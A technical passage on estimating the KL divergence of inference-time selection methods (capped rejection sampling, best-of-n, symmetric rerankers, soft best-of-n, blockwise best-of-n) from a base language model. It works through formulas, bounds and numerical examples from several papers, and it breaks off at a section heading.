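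log a(y) + Σ_{t<i} log(1 − a(y_t)) − log g(i)

over the positions and the new samples. The term log a(y) drops out when i = K, because the sampler accepts the last draw in any case. Averaging over responses from the policy gives a lower bound on the divergence, and no likelihoods are needed.

The bound is loose because the new samples come from the whole base model, including responses that the sampler would probably have accepted. In the running example, with acceptance probabilities 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5 and a cap of four draws, the divergence is 0.060 nats, but the best choice of g gives a bound of 0.018 nats. The bound is useless for a hard filter, because a new sample that passes the filter contributes log 0, or minus infinity, unless g always chooses the first position, in which case the bound is zero. Lawson and colleagues designed the bound for training, where it replaces an estimate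 of Z at every step. An estimate of Z or w is more informative for measuring a divergence.

### Refusal messages

Instead of the last draw, the operator may return a fixed message such as "I can't help with that" after K failures. The policy returns this message with probability f = (1 − w)^K. Let ε be the probability that the base model writes exactly this message, and suppose the message itself would fail the filter. Then

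KL(π||π0) = (1 − f) log[(1 − f)/w] + f log(f/ε)

For w = 0.3 and K = 4, f is 0.240 and the first term is 0.706 nats. The second depends on the wording:

| Base probability of the exact message | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.47 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.00 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 16.95 |

If the base model cannot produce the message, the divergence is infinite. The large values arise because the policy often returns a string that the base model almost never writes, even if the base model often refuses with different wording. They are not estimation errors, because the engineer can compute ε with one forward pass.

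An engineer who does not care about the wording can group all refusals together. Suppose the base model refuses 5% of the time and these refusals also fail the filter. If each response is recorded only as passing, refusing or neither, the divergence is 1.08 nats however the message is worded. By the data-processing inequality, this is a lower bound on the full divergence.

Allowing more retries also reduces the message's contribution to the KL divergence. With K = 20, the policy returns the message less than once in a thousand requests, so even a message with base probability 10⁻³⁰ adds only 0.05 nats.

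## Best-of-n and other reranking

Every response that passes a hard filter has the same log-ratio, but under best-of-n the log-ratio depends on how the response ranks. It is low for a poor response, which is selected only when no other draw is better, and high for a good one.

### The probability that a response wins

Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model sample has a reward no higher than that of y, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. Suppose for now that no two different responses have the same reward. The highest reward among n draws is then at most that of y with probability F(y)^n, and strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. Best-of-n returns y in the remaining cases, so

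π(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

In the running example, the rewards rise from A to D. With n = 4, the policy is:

| Answer | π0 | F | π | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.026 | −2.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.215 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.416 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.344 | 1.24 |

The divergence is 0.587 nats.

### The formula for responses that never repeat

We can picture the base model as a line from 0 to 1, divided into segments in order of increasing reward from left to right. Each response y occupies a segment of length π0(y|x), which runs from F⁻(y) to F(y). Drawing a response is the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line, and best-of-n returns the response whose segment contains the rightmost of n points.

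A long response has a tiny probability, so its segment is practically a single point u, the reward quantile of the response. The rightmost of n uniform points has density n·u^(n−1), while a single point has density 1. The log-ratio is therefore

log n + (n − 1) log u

Under the policy, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Averaging the log-ratio gives

KL(π||π0) = log n − (n − 1)/n

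The formula gives 0.636 nats for n = 4, 1.835 for n = 16 and 3.615 for n = 100. It contains neither the reward nor the base model, so an engineer can compute it without sampling. If the n candidates come from a prompted model q, the formula gives the divergence from q. To get the divergence from π0, the engineer has to add the average of log q(y|x) − log π0(y|x), as with a filter on q.

### Why it is an upper bound

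Many papers used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. Their proof compares the two sides one segment at a time. For a segment from a to b,

(b^n − a^n) log[(b^n − a^n)/(b − a)] ≤ ∫ n·v^(n−1) log(n·v^(n−1)) dv, with v running from a to b

The left side is the response's contribution to the true divergence, and the right side is what the segment would contribute if it consisted of infinitely many different responses. The right side minus the left is b^n − a^n times the KL divergence of the distribution with density proportional to v^(n−1) from the uniform distribution, both on the segment, so it is never negative. Adding up the right sides over all segments gives the integral from 0 to 1, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

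Mroueh derives the same bound from the data-processing inequality, which applies because replacing a point on the line by the response whose segment contains it discards information. The proof also shows that the formula is exact when rewards have a continuous distribution and no two responses have the same reward. Recent work cites the formula as an inequality. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) does so when comparing best-of-n with the policy that maximises reward under a KL constraint.

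The gap between the formula and the true divergence can grow without limit. In Beirami and colleagues' example, the base model gives two answers with probability one half each, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws are that answer, which has probability 2^−n. The divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of best-of-n's output, so it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693 nats. With n = 10 the divergence is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.403. With n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.909.

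If the best response has probability ε∞ under the base model, the divergence levels off at log(1/ε∞) once n is much larger than 1/ε∞, while the formula keeps rising with log n.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two base-model samples are identical. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the gap for n = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats. This bound is often much larger than the actual gap. For 100 equally likely answers and n = 10, the bound is 1.8 nats, which is more than the formula's own value, but the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. The formula is accurate here because n is well below the number of answers.

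### An estimate from the base probability alone

For short or predictable answers, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and ε, the base probability of the returned response:

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε)

The estimator treats the returned response as the best possible one, which occupies the segment from 1 − ε to 1. The second term is the exact contribution of that segment, and the first is the integral from 0 to 1 − ε, computed as if every other response were too unlikely to be drawn more than once. When nε is small, d_n is close to log n − (n − 1)/n, and when nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε). d_n is never negative and never exceeds the formula.

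The engineer averages d_n over returned responses. One forward pass of the base model gives ε, so the calculation needs no rewards and no extra samples. In the running example the results are:

| n | True divergence | Mean of d_n | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.587 | 0.622 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 1.677 | 1.707 | 1.835 |
| 100 | 2.302 | 2.302 | 3.615 |

When n is small, the estimator barely improves on the formula, and the gap comes mostly from the segments of A and B rather than from the best answer. The estimator does much better when n is large and the policy nearly always returns D.

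If ε is the probability of the response with the highest possible reward, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. The engineer usually does not know which response that is, so the estimator sets ε to the probability of the returned response instead. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's mean is still an upper bound. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. The conjecture is easy to check for two equally likely responses, because ε is always 1/2 and d_n exceeds the true divergence by exactly the formula divided by 2^n, which is 0.0014 nats for n = 10.

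### Tests of d_n

Beirami and colleagues first tested the estimator on uniform distributions over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers. The true divergence levelled off when n was about as large as the number of answers, and d_n followed it closely. With ten answers and n = 10, the true divergence is 1.361 nats, d_n is 1.379 and the formula gives 1.403. With n = 100, the true divergence and d_n are both 2.302, while the formula gives 3.615. Every answer in these tests has the same ε, and therefore the same d_n.

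In a harder case with five answers, the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence rises to about log 4, stays there until n is large enough for the best answer to appear among the samples, and then rises again. At n = 10,000, the true divergence is 5.67 nats, the mean of d_n is 5.68 and the formula gives 8.21.

Beirami and colleagues also ran tests on a real model, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, at temperature 1 with four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. In one test, the reward was the response's log-likelihood under the base model. For two prompts with predictable responses, including "What is the capital of France?", the formula was too high even at n of about 20. The estimator was well below the formula and very close to the proven bound, which they computed by estimating the best response's probability from 100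 samples. They describe the four prompts as cherry-picked. The likelihood reward also makes a visible gap more likely, because it selects the most probable response and so gives the largest ε. In a second test, they rewarded short responses and saw similar trends.

We can infer little from these tests about essays or long chains of reasoning, because a 300-token response can easily have a base probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. In that case nε is negligible, and d_n agrees with the formula to many decimal places.

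### How many responses d_n needs

Since d_n lies between 0 and log n, its standard deviation is at most log n. Beirami and colleagues conclude that averaging over a number of responses proportional to log n × log(1/δ) guarantees a standard deviation below δ. This cannot be right, because the standard deviation of an average over M responses falls only as 1/√M. The guarantee requires

M ≥ (log n/δ)²

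Halving δ multiplies this number by four, but only adds a fixed amount to theirs, so no constant of proportionality can reconcile the two.

The difference is large for their five-answer distribution. At n = 10,000, d_n is 8.18 nats when the policy returns the best answer and 1.39 when it returns another one, with a standard deviation of 3.28. For δ = 0.05, log n × log(1/δ) is about 28, and an average over 28 responses has a standard deviation of 0.62 nats. Reducing that to 0.05 nats takes about 4,300 responses, each the best of 10,000 draws. The general condition requires about 34,000 because log n overstates the standard deviation here.

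Such cases are unusual. In the running example with n = 4, d_n has a standard deviation of only 0.016 nats, less than its bias of 0.035 nats. For long responses, d_n is practically constant, so a single sample is enough.

### k1 is well behaved and k3 is not

An engineer who knows the reward quantile of each returned response can also average the log-ratio itself, which is k1. In the limit where responses never repeat, the log-ratio is log n minus (n − 1) times an exponential variable with mean 1/n. The standard deviation of that variable is also 1/n, so k1 has a standard deviation of

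(n − 1)/n

for a single response. It is always below 1 nat, however large n is. Reducing it to a tenth of the divergence takes 139 responses for n = 4 and 26 for n = 16.

k3 has the right mean in this limit, because best-of-n excludes nothing. However, r = π0(y|x)/π(y|x) is now 1/(n·u^(n−1)), and the mean of its square is

∫ n·u^(n−1) × 1/(n²·u^(2n−2)) du = (1/n) ∫ u^−(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

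This integral is infinite for every n ≥ 2, so k3 has infinite variance, as does every control variate estimator with a nonzero coefficient on r − 1. The best coefficient is therefore zero, which gives k1.

The k3 estimate is usually too low. The mean of r is 1, and responses in the bottom half of the reward ranking contribute 0.5 of that. With n = 16, the policy returns such a response on average once in 65,536 requests. A sample of 1,000 responses will typically include none below the 60th percentile, and averaging k3 over it will give around 1.2 nats instead of 1.835.

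When a model has few possible answers, the estimators have finite variance, but the same responses still make the estimates noisy. In the running example with n = 4, the standard deviation is 0.79 nats for k1 and 1.84 for k3. More than half of k3's mean comes from answer A, which the policy returns about once in 39 requests.

### Estimating the quantile

To estimate u for a returned response, the engineer draws m new responses from the base model, scores them, and takes the share whose reward is no higher than the returned response's. The n − 1 losing candidates cannot be used because they all scored lower than the winner. They would always give u = 1 and a log-ratio of log n, which is too high by (n − 1)/n on average. Candidates that the system drew for other requests with the same prompt can be used.

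The factor n − 1 in the log-ratio magnifies errors in the estimate of u. If u is estimated from m separate samples for each returned response, the error adds about (n − 1)/m to the variance of a single log-ratio. For n = 16 and m = 100, this adds 0.15 to the variance of 0.88 that k1 has when the quantiles are known. The bias is small, about −1/(2m).

Using the same m samples for all returned responses takes less compute, but the errors no longer average out across responses. The result has a standard deviation of at least roughly (n − 1)/√((2n − 1)m), no matter how many responses the engineer scores. For n = 16, this minimum is 0.27 nats with 100 samples and 0.085 with 1,000.

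If a response has a noticeable base probability, u is not a single number, and the full ratio is

π(y|x)/π0(y|x) = [F^n − (F⁻)^n]/(F − F⁻) = F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)

When rewards are distinct, F⁻ is F minus π0(y|x), so the engineer has to estimate only F. The sum on the right is safer to compute, because subtracting two nearly equal powers loses precision. For answer C in the running example with n = 4, the sum is 0.729 + 0.567 + 0.441 + 0.343 = 2.08.

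When responses are long and their rewards are distinct, the formula already gives the average log-ratio, so the quantile isn't needed. It is useful for the log-ratio of an individual response, for short answers, and for rewards with ties.

### Tied rewards

Many rewards take only a few values, such as passing or failing a unit test, or a mark from 1 to 10. If several of the n candidates share the highest reward, suppose the system picks one of them at random or returns the first. F^n − (F⁻)^n is then the probability that the returned response has this reward, and the tied responses share it in proportion to their base probabilities. They all have the same ratio,

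[F^n − (F⁻)^n]/(F − F⁻)

where F − F⁻ is now the base probability of the reward value, not of a single response. The divergence over responses equals the divergence over reward values. The formula remains an upper bound, as Mroueh shows under the assumption that responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities.

With a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n has the same output distribution as a filter capped at n draws, so the formula for capped retries applies. For an acceptance rate of 0.3, the divergence is at most log(1/0.3), or 1.204 nats.

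The estimator d_n does not account for tied rewards. It uses the base probability of the text, which is tiny for a long program whether or not a thousand other programs pass the same tests. With n = 100, d_n gives 3.615 nats when the true divergence is 1.204. For such rewards, the engineer should count how many base-model samples score at or below each value and put the resulting F and F⁻ into the ratio. Beirami and colleagues assume distinct rewards, but their test with short responses violates this assumption because many responses have the same length.

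A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the shorter text, acts as a second reward. It ranks responses that tie on the first reward and usually raises the divergence.

### Rerankers without a score

Some selection methods do not give each response its own reward. A vote depends on how many candidates agree, and a judge model may compare candidates in pairs. F and F⁻ are then undefined, but the density ratio still has a simple form if the reranker is symmetric, meaning the order of the candidates does not affect its choice.

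The policy returns y if, for one of the n positions, the candidate there is y and the reranker selects it. By symmetry, every position contributes equally. The probability that the first candidate is y is π0(y|x), so

π(y|x) = n × π0(y|x) × s(y)

where s(y) is the probability that the reranker selects the first candidate, given that it is y and the other n − 1 are fresh samples from the base model. Therefore

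π(y|x)/π0(y|x) = n·s(y)

If several candidates are identical, s(y) counts only the selection of this particular copy. A judge that favours the first response it reads is not symmetric, but shuffling the candidates makes it symmetric.

For best-of-n without repeats, s(y) is u^(n−1), the probability that the other candidates all score lower. For a vote, suppose the base model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and one wrong answer otherwise, and the system returns the majority answer of three candidates. If a given candidate is right, the other two are both right with probability 0.36, and it is then selected with probability 1/3. Exactly one of the others is right with probability 0.48, and it is then selected with probability 1/2. If neither is right, it loses. This gives s = 0.36/3 + 0.48/2 = 0.36, and a ratio of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. Direct calculation gives the same ratio, since the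 vote is right with probability 0.648 and 0.648/0.6 = 1.08.

### Estimating the selection probability

The identity allows the missing likelihood to be estimated by experiment. In each trial, we take a returned response, draw n − 1 new candidates from the base model and run the reranker on the whole set. The share of trials in which the reranker selects the returned response estimates s(y). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that, for soft best-of-n, averaging the logarithm of this kind of estimate underestimates the true divergence on average, but approaches it as the number of trials grows.

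With a reranker that picks a single winner, the response may lose every trial, and the logarithm is then minus infinity. Continuing until the response wins avoids this. If that takes M′ trials, the harmonic estimator gives

log n − H(M′−1)

as an unbiased estimate of the log-ratio. The average of 1/s(y) over returned responses is at most n, so a returned response needs at most n trials on average, or n(n − 1) base-model samples. For n = 16 that is 240. A few responses take far longer, since a response in the middle of a best-of-16 ranking wins only one trial in 32,768.

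### Limits for any reranker

Since s(y) is at most 1, the identity again bounds the divergence by log n. The same bound applies to voting. In self-consistency, each candidate is a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, and returning the winning answer amounts to selecting one of the candidates that gave it. The divergence over chains and answers together is therefore at most log n, and by the data-processing inequality, so is the divergence over answers alone.

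A tighter limit, log n − (n − 1)/n, holds for every selection rule. A rule can return a response from a given set only if at least one draw falls in it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − w)^n for a set with base probability w. When no response repeats, best-of-n returns a response from the top fraction w of its own ranking with exactly this probability, for every w, so no other rule can concentrate the output more. The divergence is an average of a convex function of π/π0, so it is largest for the most concentrated distribution. With ten draws, the maximum under any rule is 1.40 nats, compared with 2.30 from log n.

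Voting usually produces a divergence far below the limit. In the example with two answers, a vote among 15 chains raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.787, a divergence of 0.079 nats, compared with a limit of 1.77. As the number of chains grows, the divergence approaches only log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. If the system compared whole essays instead of short answers, every candidate would get one vote and the policy would be identical to the base model.

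The cap on the ratio also limits which policies a reranker can approximate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) draws on a result by Block and Polyanskiy about how many base-model samples any algorithm needs to reproduce a target policy to a given accuracy. For example, suppose the target policy always returns D, which has a base probability of 0.1. With four draws, a reranker can return D with a probability of at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so it fails to return D at least 60% of the time. By the same bound, returning D 95% of the time takes at least ten draws. The actual minimum is 29, because some sets of draws contain D more than once.

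### Blockwise best-of-n

Best-of-n can also run during generation. Blockwise best-of-n draws n continuations of B tokens each, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats from there until the response ends. This requires a scorer that can rate unfinished text, such as the prefix scorer in controlled decoding.

By the chain rule, the divergence is the sum of the contributions of the blocks, and each block contributes at most log n − (n − 1)/n, whatever came before. Beirami and colleagues therefore obtain

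KL(π||π0) ≤ (average number of blocks) × [log n − (n − 1)/n]

where a shorter block at the end counts as a whole one. A 300-token response in blocks of 30 tokens has ten blocks, so with n = 4 the bound is 6.36 nats, compared with 0.636 for choosing among four complete responses. Both procedures generate about 1,200 tokens. The blockwise policy can move much further because it chooses ten times. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller.

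If the blocks are long enough not to repeat and their scores are distinct, the bound is exact. Multiplying the formula by the number of blocks then gives the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, with blocks in place of tokens, which varies only with the length of the response. Averaging log-ratios estimated from quantiles would be much noisier. Each block adds ((n − 1)/n)² to the variance of a response's log-ratio, so with ten blocks and n = 4 the standard deviation is 2.4 nats, even if the quantiles are known.

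Short blocks repeat often, which loosens the bound. With single-token blocks, the engineer can compute the policy's exact likelihood, as with a guided decoder, provided the scorer gives a fixed value to every token in the vocabulary. Sorting the tokens by value gives F and F⁻ at each step, and each token's exact probability is F^n − (F⁻)^n. If the running example described the next token at every step, the exact divergence for 300 tokens with n = 4 would be 176 nats, while the bound gives 191.

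## Soft best-of-n and resampling by normalised weights

With hard best-of-n, the operator can adjust only the number of draws. Soft best-of-n adds a temperature. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) define the procedure in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. It draws N responses from the base model, gives each the weight exp(reward/β), and divides each weight by the total for the pool of N candidates. It then returns one candidate at random, using these normalised weights λ₁ … λ_N as probabilities. When the temperature β is close to zero, the highest reward nearly always wins, as in hard best-of-n. When β is very large, every candidate is equally likely to win and the output is that of the base model. (The other two papers discussed here write β for the reciprocal.)

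Softer selection can help when the reward model is poor. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues generated responses with Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, and had GPT-4o judge how harmless they were. With a weak reward model, hard best-of-n got worse at large N, and soft selection reduced this decline. They measured response quality but not the policy's KL divergence.

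### Three distributions

As N grows, the policy approaches a tilted version of the base model,

p(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(reward/β) / C

where C is the average of exp(reward/β) over base-model responses. This target p has the highest expected reward of all policies with the same divergence from the base model. The policy π that users actually meet has a finite N and lies somewhere between π0 and p.

In the running example, let the weights of A, B, C and D be 3, 4, 6 and 12, which makes the target uniform. With two draws, the distributions are:

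| Answer | Weight | π0 | π for N = 2 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 | 0.332 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 0.290 | 0.25 |
| C | 6 | 0.2 | 0.232 | 0.25 |
| D | 12 | 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.25 |

The π column follows from the identity π/π0 = N·s(y), where s(y) is the probability that the reranker selects a given candidate y. For D, s is 0.4 × 12/15 + 0.3 × 12/16 + 0.2 × 12/18 + 0.1 × 12/24 = 0.728, so π/π0 is 1.457.

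Three divergences are easy to confuse here. The policy's divergence from the base model, KL(π||π0), is 0.018 nats. The target's divergence from the base model, KL(p||π0), is 0.122 nats, and its divergence from the policy, KL(p||π), is 0.045 nats.

Verdun and colleagues bound the last of these:

KL(p||π) ≤ log(1 + V/N)

V is the variance of the weights over base-model responses, divided by their squared mean. In the example, V is 0.302, so the bound is 0.141 nats for N = 2 and falls below 0.01 nats at N = 31. A small KL(p||π) means that the policy is close to its target, but the target may be many nats from the base model.

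Strong selection needs far more draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues simplify the bound to sinh²(1/(2β))/N. With β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 nats only at about 550,000 draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL(p||π0)) draws, or about 3,000 for a target 8 nats from π0. A system that draws only 16 responses for such a target has a policy quite unlike it, so the target's divergence is the wrong figure to report for that system.

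### The entropy of the weights

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis study an estimator for this setting in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. For one pool of candidates it is

log N − H, with H = −Σ λ_i log λ_i

H is the entropy of the normalised weights. If two candidates have normalised weights of 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.325 and the estimate is log 2 − H = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The estimate is 0 when all the weights are equal and log N when one candidate has all the weight. The calculation uses only the rewards and β, without any likelihoods or the constant C.

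The estimate is also the average of log(Nλ) for the returned candidate, taken over the random selection. In the pool above, log(Nλ) is log 1.8 = 0.588 with probability 0.9 and log 0.2 = −1.609 with probability 0.1, which averages to 0.368. An operator who recorded only the returned candidate's weight could average log(Nλ) over requests and get the same mean, but the random selection would add noise.

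### An upper bound on the policy's divergence

The average of log N − H over pools is at least KL(π||π0). To prove this, Phan and colleagues compare two ways of picking a candidate from the same pool, one by weight and one uniformly at random. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions over pools and picks is exactly the mean of log N − H. By the data-processing inequality, keeping only the picked response cannot increase this divergence. The bound follows because the response is a sample from π when picked by weight and from the base model π0 when picked uniformly.

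In the running example with N = 2, the mean of the estimator is 0.039 nats, more than twice the true 0.018. For weak selection, expanding both quantities for weights close to their mean gives

KL(π||π0) ≈ (1 − 1/N)² KL(p||π0)

mean of the estimator ≈ (1 − 1/N) KL(p||π0)

The relative error is therefore about 1/(N − 1), which is 100% for two draws but only 7% for 16.

The estimator overstates the divergence more when selection is strong. As β approaches zero and one candidate takes all the weight, the estimator approaches log N, but the true divergence of hard best-of-n is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. With N = 16 and long responses, the estimate is 2.77 nats and the true divergence is 1.84.

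The engineer has to compute the estimate with pools of the size the system uses, because the estimator converges to KL(p||π0) as the pool grows. In the running example, merging a hundred recorded pools for the same prompt to reduce noise would give about 0.122 nats for a policy whose divergence is 0.018.

### How the target limits both quantities

Phan and colleagues also prove that KL(π||π0) never exceeds KL(p||π0). They assume that the candidates are independent, that p and π0 can produce the same responses, and that KL(p||π0) is finite, but they don't require rewards to be bounded.

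The proof compares two ratios for each response, t = p/π0 and h = π/π0. A response with a larger t also has a larger h, but h grows more slowly than t because a candidate's weight is also part of the total it is divided by. The two ratios are equal at some value c, and for every other response h lies between t and c. In the running example, c is about 1.10, D has t = 2.5 and h = 1.457, and A has t = 0.625 and h = 0.830. Finite sampling pulls every ratio towards c. The two divergences are the averages of h log h and t log t over base-model responses. Since x log x is convex and h and t both average to 1, pulling the ratios towards c can only reduce the average of x log x.

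Their third result is that the estimator's mean is less than KL(p||π0) + log 2 for every N, which limits how far it can overshoot the target. The proof starts from the distribution of the pool given that the system returned the first candidate. The KL divergence of this distribution from the pool's original distribution equals the estimator's mean, and the chain rule splits it into two parts. The part for the first candidate, given the others, is at most KL(p||π0) by the same pulling argument. The part for the other candidates is at most log[2N/(N + 1)], which is below log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

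The estimator can exceed the target's divergence when the weights act as a filter. Suppose 30% of base-model responses pass and failing responses have negligible weight. If m of the N candidates pass, they share the weight equally, and the estimate is log N − log m = −log(m/N). This is the upward-biased plug-in estimate from the section on rejection sampling, except that a pool with no passing candidate gives 0 instead of infinity. With N = 10, the estimate averages 1.253 nats, while the target's divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.204, and the policy's is 1.051.

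The constant log 2 is probably larger than necessary. Phan and colleagues searched for large overshoots and found at most 0.084 nats with two outcomes. They found 0.142 nats, at N = 320, when the base model put 1% of its probability on a component matching the target. They found nothing substantially larger in a million random pairs of distributions over 256 outcomes, and suggest that the best constant may be near 0.15.

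The theorem bounds the estimator's excess over the target's divergence by log 2, but it doesn't directly bound the excess over the policy's own divergence. In the hard limit with N = 16, the estimator is 0.94 nats above the policy's divergence, which is more than log 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the target's divergence is much larger than the policy's under such strong selection. The paper describes the estimator as closely tracking the true divergence, and it did in the paper's tests, but the theorems don't guarantee this when selection is strong and N is small.

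### A lower bound from fresh candidates

A second calculation bounds KL(π||π0) from below. It repeats the selection-probability experiment from the previous section, with M sets of N − 1 fresh candidates for each returned response, but averages the response's normalised weight over the sets instead of counting wins. The logarithm of N times this mean is too low on average, but it is always finite because no weight is zero.

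In the running example with N = 2, the mean is −0.007 nats for one fresh set and about 0.016 for ten. With ten sets, the two calculations therefore give 0.016 and 0.039, which bracket the true value of 0.018.

Phan and colleagues replace a negative final average with zero. The clipped average still converges to the right value, but clipping raises its mean, so their proof that the mean is a lower bound applies only to the unclipped average. Keeping negative averages preserves that lower bound.

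The lower bound also requires more draws: N + M(N − 1) for one returned response with M fresh sets, compared with N for one evaluation of the upper bound. In a test with 1,000 outcomes and equal sampling budgets, the lower bound varied much more from run to run than the upper bound, particularly for small and moderate N. Using one fresh set per response and scoring more responses usually gave the narrowest spread, but it also increases the downward bias, so the estimates can cluster around the wrong value.

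### Bounds that need no samples

Aminian and colleagues proved an earlier guarantee. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then

KL(π||π0) ≤ log[N / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−R/β))]

A candidate's normalised weight is largest when it has reward R and the other N − 1 candidates have reward 0, which gives 1/(1 + (N − 1) exp(−R/β)). The ratio π/π0 is N times an average of normalised weights, so its logarithm is at most log[N/(1 + (N − 1) exp(−R/β))]. By the same argument, log N − H is at most this value for every pool.

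An operator can compute the guarantee before generating anything, but it depends on the rewards only through their range, so it is the same whether the best responses are common under the base model or one in a million. In the running example, R/β is log 4, and the guarantee for N = 2 is 0.470 nats, about 26 times the true value. As N grows, the guarantee rises to R/β, or 1.386 nats, although the policy's divergence never exceeds 0.122 nats.

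Aminian and colleagues compared the guarantee with the actual divergence for a uniform base model and rewards of at most 1, with N equal to 10, 100 and 500. They report that the gap between the two vanishes as selection approaches hard best-of-n. That cannot be right, because the guarantee then tends to log N, while the divergence of best-of-n is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. This leaves a gap of at least (N − 1)/N in the limit, which is 0.9 nats for N = 10.

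The limit that holds for every selection rule, log N − (N − 1)/N, is often tighter than this guarantee. In the running example, where N = 2, the limit is 0.193 nats and the guarantee is 0.470 nats. With N = 16, the bounded-reward guarantee is tighter only if R/β is below about 2.27.

A third bound is useful when selection is weak and N is large. The variance argument that gave (B/β)²/8 for each step of a guided decoder also applies to whole responses, so KL(p||π0) is at most (R/β)²/8. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is never larger than its target's, so the bound holds for every N. In the running example, the bound is 0.240 nats.

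### Tests against exact values

Phan and colleagues tested the estimator on distributions with eight outcomes, few enough that they could compute the policy exactly by enumerating the possible pools. They kept the base model fixed and used four reward profiles, ranging from one that gave high rewards to outcomes likely under the base model to one that gave them to rare outcomes. For each combination of profile, β and N, they estimated the mean of log N − H from 50,000 pools.

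The estimator stayed close to the exact divergence in all these settings, and both rose when the high rewards moved to rare outcomes. The bounded-reward guarantee was the same for all four profiles. In one setting R/β was 12, so the guarantee tends to 12 nats. If the highest reward goes to the most likely of eight outcomes, that outcome has a base probability of at least 1/8, so the divergence cannot exceed log 8, or 2.08 nats.

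In another eight-outcome example, the estimator's mean reached 0.603 nats at N = 6, above the target's 0.559, and fell at larger N.

The researchers then tested how many pools an engineer has to average. They placed normal distributions on a grid of 1,000 points and shifted them so that the target was 1, 4 or 12 nats from the base model. Exact enumeration was no longer practical, so they used 50,000 returned responses, with 2,000 fresh sets each, to compute reference values for the policy's divergence. An average over 16 pools was usually above the reference value, and an average over 64 was very close to the estimator's true mean. They found similar results for 16 other pairs of distributions, including ones with two peaks, heavy tails and irregular shapes.

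The spread was larger for the target at 4 nats than for the one at 1 nat, but smaller again at 12. The estimator lies between 0 and log N, and a variable with mean m in that range has a variance of at most m(log N − m). With K pools, the standard deviation is therefore at most

√[m(log N − m)/K]

This is largest when m is halfway between the limits. When the target is distant, nearly every pool gives a value close to log N, so the values vary little. For N = 16, the worst-case standard deviation is 0.35 nats with 16 pools and 0.17 with 64. Guaranteeing a standard deviation of at most 0.05 nats takes about 770 pools.

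The upper bound can be tight for larger N. With N = 64 and a two-peaked target whose divergence from the base model was 1.994 nats, the policy's divergence was 1.895 nats and the estimator's mean was 1.969 nats.

### From small spaces to language models

None of the three papers measures these divergences for a language model, but the theorems hold for any number of possible responses. A grid of 1,000 points is also less restrictive than it seems, because the ratio π/π0 depends on a response only through its weight. The true divergence and the estimator's mean therefore depend only on how the weights are distributed over base-model responses, so they are the same for a language model as for a small example with the same distribution of weights.

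An engineer can therefore study a real system with little compute. After drawing and scoring a few thousand responses to one prompt, a program can assemble any number of simulated pools from the stored rewards, at any N and β, without running the language model again. This approximates both the upper bound and the policy's divergence, but the approximation misses any kind of response too rare to appear in the stored sample.

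Those rare responses are the main reason not to treat 16 or 64 pools as a general rule. Suppose the base model writes one kind of response once in a thousand times, and a reward model overrates it, giving it 10,000 times the weight of any other response. With N = 16, the policy's divergence is 0.029 nats and the estimator's mean is 0.044. But only 1.6% of pools contain such a response, and every other pool gives an estimate of exactly 0. An average over 64 pools therefore has a 36% chance of being 0, which is below the true divergence even though the estimator's mean is above it. The synthetic tests cannot show whether real reward models produce weights like this at the temperatures operators use.

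An average over many prompts can be estimated from the candidate pools that the deployed system already generates. Each request gives one value of log N − H, and the expected value of their average is at least the policy's average divergence. The proofs require each request's candidates to be drawn independently from π0, so they do not apply to a system that removes duplicates or asks the model for ten different answers in one response.

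## Self-refinement and randomised prompts

In a self-refinement loop, the model reads its own draft and a critique before writing the final response, so the hidden text can affect every token, whereas the losing candidates in soft best-of-n affect only which response the user receives. The likelihood of a response is therefore the sum over traces given in the first section, Σ_z π(z|x) π(y|x, z). If the loop runs several times, z includes all earlier versions and critiques. The same sum applies to randomised prompts, where z is the instruction or set of worked examples that the operator draws for each request.

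### Sums that are short enough to compute

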